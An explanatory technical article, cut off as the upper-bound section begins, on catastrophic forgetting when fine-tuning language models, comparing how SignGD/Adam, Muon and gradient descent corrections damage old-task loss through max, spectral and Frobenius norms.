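# Catastrophic forgetting during fine-tuning: how update size and optimizer geometry bound the loss on the original task

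## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the size of an update

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of a neural network's earlier abilities after further training on new material. In current language models it arises mostly during fine-tuning, when developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's support conversations or worked mathematics problems. Fine-tuning an open base model is now the main way language models reach production, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), so forgetting can affect a large share of the models in use.

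Catastrophic forgetting was observed long before language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them, and then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single pass through the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. They also replicated a human memory study in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list. After the same amount of training on the second list, people retained about half of the first list and the network retained almost none. Changing the learning rate, adding units and freezing some of the connections did not solve the problem, but training on both lists at once did. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same pattern in recognition-memory experiments with both small and large networks. McCloskey and Cohen also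 concluded that more new learning causes more disruption. Much recent work on forgetting quantifies this relationship, using the change in the network's weights to measure the amount of new learning.

### A layer, its loss and its gradient

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are stored in matrices. A layer multiplies its input vector $x$, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output vector $y = Wx$. Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one entry of the output. A large language model stacks many such layers with nonlinear operations between them, but a single matrix is enough to show most of the arithmetic of forgetting.

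Take a matrix $W$ with rows $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and an input $x = (1, 2)$. The output is $(2, 3)$. If the right answer was $(3, 3)$, the first entry is too low by 1. A loss function turns such errors into one number, and a common choice is half the sum of the squared errors, which is 0.5 in this case. (Language models use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word or word fragment, but the reasoning is the same.)

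The gradient $G$ is a matrix of the same shape as $W$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises. For the squared loss, that entry is the error in the corresponding output times the corresponding input, so the gradient here has rows $(-1, -2)$ and $(0, 0)$. Subtracting a tenth of it from $W$ gives rows $(2.1, 0.2)$ and $(1, 1)$, which changes the output to $(2.5, 3)$ and halves the error.

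Pretraining repeats steps of this kind over an enormous quantity of text. The Kimi Team, in the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), gives a figure of 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for one model. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights $W_0$ and continues with new data. It ends at $W_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the correction, the total change in the weights. Forgetting is then the rise in the loss on the old task:

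$$L_{\text{old}}(W_0 + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(W_0).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning computes gradients only from the new examples. These gradients carry no information about $L_{\text{old}}$, so any change the update makes to performance on the old task is a side effect.

### Three ways to measure a matrix

To say that a large correction does more damage, we have to define "large". Three norms are common measures of a vector's size. The 1-norm $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm $\|x\|_2$ is the ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the infinity-norm $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. For $x = (3, -4)$, they are 7, 5 and 4.

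Matrices have counterparts. The max norm $\|A\|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute entry, and the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm $\|A\|_2$ takes more work: it is the greatest factor by which $A$ can lengthen any vector, that is, the largest possible value of $\|Ax\|_2 / \|x\|_2$. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 7 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

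The max norm of $A$ is 7, and its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{1 + 25 + 49 + 25} = 10$. The matrix $A^\top A$ has rows $(50, 40)$ and $(40, 50)$ and eigenvalues 90 and 10. The singular values of $A$ are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 9.49 and 3.16, and the spectral norm is the larger one. As a check, $A$ sends $(1, 1)$ to $(6, 12)$, which is about 9.49 times as long, and $(1, -1)$ to $(-4, 2)$, which is about 3.16 times as long.

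Every matrix has a decomposition of this sort, $A = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, and $A$ sends them to the perpendicular output directions given by the columns of $U$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, are the factors by which $A$ stretches inputs along each direction. The rank of $A$ is the number of nonzero singular values.

On a 2×2 matrix the three norms give similar answers, but on the matrices in a language model they can be far apart. Suppose a correction to a 4096×4096 matrix changes every weight by exactly 0.001. If all the changes have the same sign, the spectral norm of the correction is 4.096. If the correction instead changes only the weights on the diagonal, again by 0.001 each, the spectral norm is 0.001. The max norm is 0.001 both times. In general, for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns,

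$$\|A\|_{\max} \le \|A\|_2 \le \|A\|_F \le \sqrt{mn}\,\|A\|_{\max}.$$

The spectral norm bounds the length of $Ax$ for an input $x$ of given length, while the max norm bounds each entry of $Ax$ for an input of given 1-norm, since $|(Ax)_i| \le \|A\|_{\max}\|x\|_1$. Both are "induced operator norms" in the terminology of *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024). Each is the size of the largest output a matrix can produce from an input of size one, for some choice of how to measure input and output.

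### How four optimizers move the weights

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gradient descent, the simplest, subtracts a multiple of the gradient:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. SignGD keeps only the sign of each entry:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(G).$$

Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by exactly $\eta$, whether its gradient was tiny or huge.

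Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, is the standard optimizer for large models. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

$$M \leftarrow \beta_1 M + (1-\beta_1) G, \qquad V \leftarrow \beta_2 V + (1-\beta_2) G^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \frac{\hat M}{\sqrt{\hat V} + \epsilon}.$$

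All operations act entry by entry. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero by also multiplying them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is a small constant.

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It treats each weight matrix as a whole, where Adam treats it as a list of separate numbers. Muon accumulates gradients in a momentum matrix $M$, takes the decomposition $M = U \Sigma V^\top$, and throws away the singular values:

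$$M \leftarrow \beta M + G, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top.$$

All nonzero singular values of the step now equal one, so the step moves as far in directions where the gradients were weak as in directions where they were strong. *Musec* (2026) gives the algorithm in this form, with an exact decomposition. Most theoretical work uses an idealized Muon that also leaves out the momentum and steps along the $UV^\top$ of the current gradient.

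An exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so real implementations approximate it with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses a few matrix multiplications. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, describes one version. It first divides $M$ by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds one. It then applies a polynomial ten times, each time changing a singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. With the coefficients of the first eight rounds (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315), a singular value of 0.01 rises to about 1.09 in four rounds, then fluctuates around one without converging. The last two rounds use the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which leave a value of exactly one unchanged and bring nearby values closer to it, so 0.7 becomes 0.97 and then 1.0004. An implementation that uses only the first set of coefficients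 produces steps whose singular values are only roughly equal, which is one reason to distinguish "idealized Muon" from Muon in practice.

The same Muon learning rate can also produce different step sizes in different implementations, because they multiply $UV^\top$ by different factors that depend on the shape of the matrix. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) lists the two main conventions for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The original factor is $\sqrt{\max(1, m/n)}$, while Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, used $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ for its earlier model Moonlight. On a 4096×4096 matrix the first factor is 1 and the second is 12.8, so at the same nominal learning rate the second gives steps with almost 13 times the spectral norm. Moonshot's factor is chosen to make the typical entry of a Muon step about as large as that of an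 AdamW step, as *MeqMuon* (2026) explains. DeepSeek adopted a similar rescaling so that it could reuse its AdamW settings.

### The steepest step depends on the norm

Gradient descent has a reputation as the method of steepest descent, but "steepest" means the greatest fall in the loss per unit of distance, and the answer changes with the measure of distance. Bernstein and Newhouse pose the problem as follows. For a small step $S$, the loss changes by about $\langle G, S\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Choose $S$ to minimize

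$$\langle G, S \rangle + \frac{c}{2}\|S\|^2,$$

where the second term charges for the size of the step and the constant $c$ sets the price. Bernstein and Newhouse show that the solution splits into two parts. Its direction is the negative of the matrix $T$ of norm one that has the largest $\langle G, T\rangle$. Its length is that largest value divided by $c$. It remains to find $T$ for each norm.

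The Frobenius norm treats a matrix as an ordinary vector, so the best $T$ points along $G$. This gives $T = G/\|G\|_F$, and the result is gradient descent.

In the max norm, the only limit is that no entry of $T$ may exceed one in absolute value. Each entry contributes $G_{ij}T_{ij}$ to the total, and that product is largest when $T_{ij}$ is $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of $G_{ij}$. The best choice is therefore $T = \mathrm{sign}(G)$, which is the SignGD update.

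In the spectral norm, write $G$ as a sum over its singular directions, $G = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. Then $\langle G, T\rangle = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k^\top T v_k$. Since $T$ cannot lengthen any vector, each $u_k^\top T v_k$ is at most one, and $T = UV^\top$ makes every one of them equal to one at the same time. That is idealized Muon. (Bernstein and Newhouse state this case for an older optimizer, Shampoo, which makes the same step once its accumulation over past gradients is off.)

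Let the matrix $A$ from above serve as a gradient. The SignGD direction is then a matrix of four ones. For Muon the direction is

$$UV^\top = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.32 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry of the gradient is $+1$, so SignGD and gradient descent both lower that weight, while Muon raises it. The total $\langle G, S\rangle$ still falls, because the other three entries more than make up for it. Dividing each method's first-order fall in the loss by the size of its step gives:

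| Step | Fall per unit of max norm | Fall per unit of spectral norm | Fall per unit of Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 14.3 | 10.5 | **10.0** |
| SignGD | **18.0** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Idealized Muon | 13.3 | **12.6** | 8.9 |

Each method is best in one column, the one for its native norm. The table also implies that, for a given small fall in the new-task loss, SignGD needs the smallest weight change as measured by the max norm, and idealized Muon needs the smallest as measured by the spectral norm. This is why the max norm is the natural unit for corrections from Adam-like optimizers and the spectral norm is the natural unit for corrections from Muon. The result covers only one small step, so it does not guarantee that thousands of steps along a curved path add up to the smallest possible correction.

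The exact solution takes shorter steps as the gradient shrinks. SignGD and Muon drop the factor that shortens them, so the learning rate alone sets the length of their steps. A SignGD step has max norm $\eta$, and an idealized Muon step has spectral norm $\eta$, even when the model already fits the new data fairly well.

Chen, Li and Liu (2026), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves a problem in which the spectral norm of each weight matrix is bounded. The unscaled form of the update shows how such a bound arises. If $\|W\|_2 \le 1/\lambda$ before a step, then the norm afterwards is at most $(1 - \eta\lambda)/\lambda + \eta = 1/\lambda$.

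### Why SignGD stands in for Adam

If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$ and $\epsilon$ is ignored, Adam's averages retain nothing from past gradients, and its step becomes $\eta\, G/\sqrt{G^2} = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G)$, which is exactly SignGD. Qu and colleagues use SignGD because it has no hidden state to track, so mathematicians can follow it step by step and often solve for where it ends up.

With its moving averages on, Adam matches SignGD less closely. A weight whose gradient stays the same still moves by about $\eta$ per step, but one whose gradient flips sign at every step hardly moves, because the average in the numerator is close to zero. Adam can also move a weight by more than $\eta$. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, if a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and then becomes nonzero, the weight moves by $0.1\eta/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about $3.2\eta$.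 So the learning rate is a good guide to the max norm of an Adam step, but not a strict limit on it. Bernstein and Newhouse say the exact role of the averages is perhaps still an open problem.

### Models that Muon trained

The choice between the two families matters for fine-tuning mainly because not every base model was pretrained with Adam. Most open models were, as Qu and colleagues note, but several of the largest recent ones were not. Moonshot pretrained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with MuonClip, a Muon variant. Qu and colleagues also list Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 as trained with Muon or its variants. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the V4 series. For Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, Moonshot's product site describes Per-Head Muon, which handles each attention head separately (Kimi, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*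 (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3's October 2026 successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of K3, so it has the same Muon-trained base.

A "Muon-trained" model is usually trained only partly with Muon. Muon works only on matrices, and in practice developers apply it to the weight matrices of the hidden layers and use AdamW for the rest. In DeepSeek-V4, the rest includes the table that turns tokens into vectors, the final layer that predicts the next token, and the weights of the normalization layers.

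Adam remains the dominant optimizer for fine-tuning, so a developer who downloads one of these models and follows common practice will fine-tune it with an optimizer from a different family than the one used to train it. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) observed less forgetting, with equal or better performance on the new task, when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as the original training.

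### Low-rank adapters

So far the correction $\Delta$ could be any matrix, which is the situation in full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts its form. Edward Hu and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a way to save memory. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is a small number that the user picks, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. (Some implementations divide $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$.) Training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. The correction has at most $r$ nonzero singular values. For a 4096×4096 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4 percent. Ranks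 vary widely in practice. O'Neill and colleagues recommend 64. In their main experiments, LoRA at that rank trained between 3.1 and 12.6 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

The formula limits the rank of the correction but not its size, since $B$ and $A$ can grow as large as training makes them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether LoRA also forgets less, and the results vary with the rank and the optimizer.

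### Comparing methods by their frontiers

The amount a model forgets during fine-tuning means little without the amount it learns, because any method can keep forgetting close to zero if the model barely learns the new task. A low learning rate preserves performance on the old task but hardly improves it on the new one, while a high rate tends to improve the new task and damage the old one.

The following numbers are invented. Methods A and B start from the same pretrained model, which has a loss of 2.50 on the old task. Each method runs at four learning rates. Lower is better for both losses.

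| Learning rate | A: new-task loss | A: old-task loss | B: new-task loss | B: old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.60 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 2.51 |
| Middle | 1.40 | 2.60 | 1.30 | 2.58 |
| High | 1.30 | 2.75 | 1.20 | 2.85 |
| Very high | 1.35 | 3.10 | 1.25 | 3.30 |

Method B is better than method A because for every run of A, there is a run of B that is at least as good on both tasks and better on one. At a new-task loss of 1.30, which both methods reach, A has forgotten 0.25 and B only 0.08. A natural way to compare the methods, using the checkpoint (the saved model) with the best new-task loss from each, obscures this result. It selects the high learning rate for both, where A has forgotten 0.25 and B 0.35, which would suggest that B learns more but also forgets more. This comparison is misleading because the two checkpoints have learned the new task to different degrees. Comparing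 A's low rate with B's middle rate is misleading for the same reason, since A appears to forget less (0.03 against 0.08) only because it has hardly learned the new task.

The remedy is to compare whole sets of runs. Each run of a method becomes a point on a plot, with new-task loss on one axis and old-task loss on the other. A point is removed if another run of the same method did better on one loss and no worse on the other. In the example, this removes the very high learning rate for both methods. The remaining points form the learning–forgetting frontier. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) defines this frontier as the lower-left edge of all the loss pairs that fine-tuning can reach from a given pretrained model. The paper uses it because, as in the example, both losses depend on the fine-tuning settings, so one checkpoint does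 not show how well a model can adapt.

Measuring a frontier takes many runs. Li and colleagues did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on four datasets and over a wide range of learning rates, to compare base models from the two optimizers. A finite set of runs can miss good settings, so a measured frontier lies on or behind the true one, apart from noise, and a method that received a coarser search will look worse than it is. Two frontiers may also cross, in which case neither method is better overall and the choice depends on how much forgetting the user will accept. For a single number, Li and colleagues use the average distance between the two curves, with a sign for which one is ahead. They also report the forgetting at a fixed level of learning, for instance where the new-task loss is 10 percent above the best that fine-tuning achieved. The second measure is easier to interpret, because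 the first adds differences in two losses that have no common scale.

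## How fitting one new example changes the answer to an old one

A model with one weight matrix, one old example and one new example is enough to produce forgetting. Qu and colleagues worked through this case with the squared loss, for which both the correction and the damage have exact formulas. The old example is an input $x$ with target $y$, and the pretrained matrix already gets it right, so $W_0x = y$. The new example is a nonzero input $z$ with target $b$. Fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the new example alone:

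$$L_{\text{new}}(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|Wz - b\|_2^2.$$

### Fine-tuning as fitting a residual

Write the fine-tuned matrix as $W_0 + \Delta$. Its output on the new input is $W_0z + \Delta z$, so the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{new}}(W_0 + \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta z - r_0\|_2^2, \qquad r_0 = b - W_0z.$$

The residual $r_0$ is the new target $b$ minus the pretrained model's output on the new input $z$. To fit the new example exactly, the weight update $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta z = r_0$. Training starts at $\Delta = 0$, so fine-tuning a pretrained matrix toward $b$ is the same problem as training a matrix of zeros toward $r_0$.

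On the old input, the error after fine-tuning is $(W_0 + \Delta)x - y$. Since $W_0x = y$, only $\Delta x$ remains, and

$$L_{\text{old}}(W_0 + \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta x\|_2^2.$$

The old loss was zero before fine-tuning, so this quantity is the whole of the forgetting.

If $z = (2, 1, 1)$ and $r_0 = (3, 4)$, the correction $\Delta$ is a 2×3 matrix with six unknown entries, but $\Delta z = r_0$ imposes only two equations, so infinitely many corrections fit the new example perfectly. As long as $z$ is not a multiple of $x$, some of these also satisfy $\Delta x = 0$ and leave the answer to $x$ unchanged. But training never uses $x$, and the correction it reaches depends on the optimizer.

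### The corrections that SignGD and Muon reach

The gradient of the new loss is

$$G = (\Delta z - r_0)\,z^\top.$$

The sign of the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sign of the error in output $i$ times the sign of $z_j$, so a SignGD step adds $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(z)^\top$ to a row whose output is too low and subtracts it from a row whose output is too high. Every row of $\Delta$ therefore remains a multiple of $\mathrm{sign}(z)^\top$. A row equal to $w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z)^\top$ contributes $w_i\|z\|_1$ to output $i$, because $\mathrm{sign}(z)\cdot z = \|z\|_1$. The fit is exact when $w_i$ is the $i$-th entry of $r_0$ divided by $\|z\|_1$, which gives

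$$\Delta_{\text{SignGD}} = \frac{r_0\,\mathrm{sign}(z)^\top}{\|z\|_1}.$$

For idealized Muon, the useful fact is that $G$ is a column vector times a row vector and so has rank one. With a single nonzero singular value, $UV^\top$ is just the error vector scaled to length one, times $z^\top$ scaled to length one. The error starts at $-r_0$ and only ever moves along the same line, so $\Delta$ remains a multiple of $r_0z^\top$. The exact fit on that line is

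$$\Delta_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{r_0\,z^\top}{\|z\|_2^2}.$$

In the example, $\|z\|_1 = 4$ and $\|z\|_2^2 = 6$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{SignGD}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.75 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Muon}} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1.33 & 0.67 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices send $(2, 1, 1)$ to $(3, 4)$. SignGD spreads the change evenly over the three inputs, while Muon puts twice as much on the first input because the first entry of $z$ is twice as large. If all the nonzero entries of $z$ had the same absolute value, the two corrections would be identical.

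For a single example, each optimizer's steepest steps also add up to the smallest correction that fits the example exactly, measured in that optimizer's native norm. Any exact fit must satisfy $\|r_0\|_\infty \le \|\Delta\|_{\max}\|z\|_1$, so its max norm is at least $4/4 = 1$. SignGD's correction reaches this bound, while Muon's has a max norm of 1.33. Any exact fit must also satisfy $\|r_0\|_2 \le \|\Delta\|_2\|z\|_2$, so its spectral norm is at least $5/\sqrt{6} \approx 2.04$. Muon's correction reaches this bound, while SignGD's has a spectral norm of 2.17.

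### Why the steps must shrink

SignGD and Muon generally overshoot at a constant learning rate because their steps do not shrink with the error. With $\eta = 0.3$ in the example, each SignGD step changes each output by $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. The first output, whose target is 3, goes from 0 to 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6, and then alternates between 2.4 and 3.6 forever.

Qu and colleagues proved convergence under three conditions on the step sizes $\eta_t$:

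$$\eta_t > 0, \qquad \eta_t \to 0, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t = \infty.$$

The second condition removes the oscillation. The third ensures that the steps add up to enough for the weights to reach their final values. A schedule of $\eta_t = 0.3/t$ satisfies all three. With $\eta_t = 0.3/t^2$ the steps add up to only about 0.49, so no weight could reach the 0.75 or 1 that SignGD's correction requires. Real fine-tuning runs are finite, so they only approximate these conditions. The learning rate usually decays toward zero, and the run is long enough for the weights to get where they need to go.

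The overshoot also appears in linear regression when every step uses a fresh random batch of examples. In *Phases of Muon*, Paquette, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that when the inputs had no preferred direction, both SignGD and Muon at a constant learning rate stalled at a nonzero loss. That loss was proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts it to a quarter.

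### Adam in place of SignGD

With one example, Adam reaches the same correction as SignGD, although SignGD is usually only a rough approximation of Adam. Each weight's gradient in a row of $\Delta$ is the row's current error times a fixed $z_j$. Adam's average of past gradients is therefore proportional to $z_j$, and the root of its average of squared gradients is proportional to $|z_j|$. Their ratio is $\mathrm{sign}(z_j)$ times a factor that is the same across the row. At each step, all the weights in a row thus move by the same amount, which varies between steps, and the row remains a multiple of $\mathrm{sign}(z)^\top$.

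This is a special case of a lemma that Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. They left out the small constant $\epsilon$ and showed that Adam, starting from zero, converges to a multiple of a sign vector whenever some multiple of that vector fits the data. This condition is hard to meet with several examples, but a single example always meets it. Qu and colleagues also ran Adam itself on a small regression problem of this kind, and it converged to the solution with the smallest max norm, as the SignGD formula predicts.

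### Gradient descent reaches Muon's correction

Plain gradient descent adds $\eta\,(r_0 - \Delta z)\,z^\top$ at each step, which is again a multiple of $r_0z^\top$. Each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\|z\|_2^2$, so the error shrinks to zero at any constant learning rate below $2/\|z\|_2^2$. In the example, that limit is 1/3, and a rate of 1/6 gives an exact fit in one step. Gradient descent converges to $r_0z^\top/\|z\|_2^2$, the same matrix that Muon reaches.

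Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general result for linear regression. If gradient descent converges to an exact fit, it converges to the one closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance, whatever the step sizes. For a matrix, that is the fit whose correction has the smallest Frobenius norm. Here that correction has rank one, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal, and it minimizes both.

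Muon and gradient descent step in the same direction here because Muon equalizes the gradient's nonzero singular values, and this gradient has only one. Only the length of the step differs. The one-example model therefore cannot show whether Muon causes more or less forgetting than gradient descent. It compares steps that follow the gradient with steps that keep only the signs of its entries.

*Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) points out that the steepest step in the spectral norm, which defines Muon, is not unique when the gradient has low rank, and adopts the usual convention that zero singular values remain zero. The Newton–Schulz iteration follows this convention automatically because its polynomial maps zero to zero. Without the convention, a correction can have the smallest possible spectral norm and still cause forgetting. For example, one could add to the Muon correction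 in the example a second component with singular value 2.04 that acts only on inputs along $(0, 1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to $z$, and produces outputs perpendicular to $r_0$. The new example would still fit exactly and the spectral norm would still be 2.04, but the loss on the old input $(0, 1, -1)$ would rise from 0 to 4.17.

With more than one example, the gradient generally has several nonzero singular values, and the two optimizers behave differently. In the matrix-recovery experiments of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), gradient descent did not reproduce Muon's behavior even with steps of the same size. The smallest-norm property can also fail. Gunasekar and colleagues give a case with only two examples in which steepest descent in a non-Euclidean norm does not reach the smallest exact fit in that norm, even with infinitely small steps.

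### The exact damage

Multiplying either correction by the old input $x$ gives a number times the residual:

$$\Delta x = c\,r_0, \qquad c_{\text{SignGD}} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(z)\cdot x}{\|z\|_1}, \qquad c_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{z \cdot x}{\|z\|_2^2}.$$

The old answer moves in the same direction as the new one, by a fraction $c$ of the distance. Inserting this into $\tfrac12\|\Delta x\|_2^2$ gives the damage from each optimizer:

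$$\text{SignGD:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_0\|_2^2\,\frac{(\mathrm{sign}(z)\cdot x)^2}{\|z\|_1^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{Muon:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_0\|_2^2\,\frac{(z\cdot x)^2}{\|z\|_2^4}.$$

The first factor, $\tfrac12\|r_0\|_2^2$, is the loss on the new example before fine-tuning. The second, $c^2$, measures how much the old and new inputs overlap. In the example, the first factor is $\tfrac12(9 + 16) = 12.5$. The damage for several possible old inputs is as follows.

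| Old input $x$ | $c$, SignGD | Damage, SignGD | $c$, Muon | Damage, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | −1/4 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.35 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/4 | 0.78 | 1/3 | 1.39 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 0.78 | 1/6 | 0.35 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 |

For the old input $(1, -1, -1)$, the products with $z$ are 2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero, so Muon leaves the old output unchanged. SignGD treats the three entries of $z$ as equal, so its products are 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1, and the old output moves from its correct value by $(-0.75, -1)$. For $(1, -1, 0)$, the sign products cancel and SignGD leaves the old output unchanged, while Muon changes the first column more than the second and leaves an error of $(0.5, 0.67)$. In the last row, the old and new inputs are identical but have different targets, so any matrix that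 fits the new example exactly replaces the old answer with the new target.

Neither optimizer is safer for every old input. If the entries of $x$ are random and independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average damage is half the squared Frobenius norm of the correction. This average is 2.34 for SignGD and 2.08 for Muon. Muon's average is never higher than SignGD's because its correction, like gradient descent's, has the smallest Frobenius norm of all exact fits. However, the inputs to a layer in a trained network are far from random.

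Once $r_0$ is known, the formulas also don't depend on which optimizer produced $W_0$. The model alone therefore gives no reason to expect less forgetting from a matched optimizer. Qu and colleagues connect optimizer matching to forgetting through upper bounds in the native norms, but they acknowledge that a full theoretical account of how a mismatch disrupts pretrained knowledge is still missing.

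### What makes the residual and the overlap large

Doubling the residual quadruples the damage to the old task. If the pretrained model's prediction for a new example is already nearly correct, fitting that example does little damage, even when the inputs overlap heavily. Doubling the length of the new input $z$ while keeping $r_0$ the same halves $c$, because smaller weight changes are enough to produce the same output.

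In a language model, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct next token corresponds to the residual. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared length of this gap to find risky updates. If a model gives 90 percent probability to the right token and 10 percent to a wrong one, the squared length is 0.02. With those probabilities swapped, it is 1.62. Training on text where the model confidently predicts the wrong token therefore produces much stronger updates. Unlike the squared loss, the usual language-model loss falls toward zero without ever reaching it, so the weights never settle at an exact fit, and the size of the correction depends on when training stops.

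Ren and colleagues also derived how one gradient step on one token changes the log-probability of another. For the final layer, which turns the hidden state $h$ (the vector of activations that reaches it) into scores for each token, the change is approximately

$$\eta\,(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}})(h_{\text{old}}\cdot h_{\text{new}}),$$

where $g$ is the vector with a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. The second factor is the overlap of inputs from the one-layer model. The first is new: it measures whether the two examples call for similar changes to the output. It has no counterpart in the damage formulas because Qu and colleagues assume that the old answer is already perfect, so any movement makes it worse. If the old answer has some error $e = W_0x - y$, the change in old-task loss is instead

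$$c\,(e\cdot r_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\|r_0\|_2^2.$$

The first term can be negative, so fitting a new example can improve an old answer that was wrong in a similar way. In this broader model, forgetting requires either overlap combined with conflict, or a movement large enough that the second term outweighs any gain from the first.

Overlap between inputs is common in networks. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a small two-layer network that stores facts. The input for each fact was a unit vector that combined a direction shared by all facts with a random direction of its own. In a high-dimensional space the random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any two facts is close to a constant $\alpha$, the strength of the shared part. Learning a new fact moves the hidden state of an old one by the new fact's error times this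 overlap. In their experiments, recall of old facts collapsed suddenly when $\alpha$ was large, and reducing $\alpha$ slowed the collapse until only gradual forgetting remained. For unit-length inputs, Muon's damage formula in the one-layer model reduces to $\alpha^2$ times the original loss on the new example. An overlap of 0.1 raises the old example's loss by 1 percent of that amount, and an overlap of 0.5 raises it by 25 percent.

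An old example is safest when it and the new example use different parts of the input. If an entry of $z$ is zero, all three optimizers leave the matching column of $W_0$ unchanged, so an old input that is nonzero only in such entries is unaffected. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, proved a similar result for features, the patterns in the data that a layer represents as directions. In their simplified model, the features of an old task receive no gradient if the new task never activates them. The updates are largest when the new task strongly activates the old features together but needs them to count in the opposite direction. Masip and colleagues add that weight decay removes the protection for inactive features, because it also acts on weights that the new data never use.

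A developer needs the old inputs to apply the exact formulas. For a language model, these include all the pretraining data, which few developers who fine-tune an open model have. Upper bounds avoid this problem by replacing the overlap with the size of the correction, which anyone with both sets of weights can measure.

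## Two upper bounds on old-task loss, in max norm and spectral norm

An upper bound on forgetting is a ceiling that the old-task loss cannot exceed after fine-tuning, however the old and new inputs overlap. Qu and colleagues prove two such bounds for the one-layer model, one using the max norm of the correction and the other its spectral norm. As before, $x$ is an old input that the pretrained matrix $W_0$ already answers correctly, and $m$ is the number of outputs. For any correction $\Delta$,

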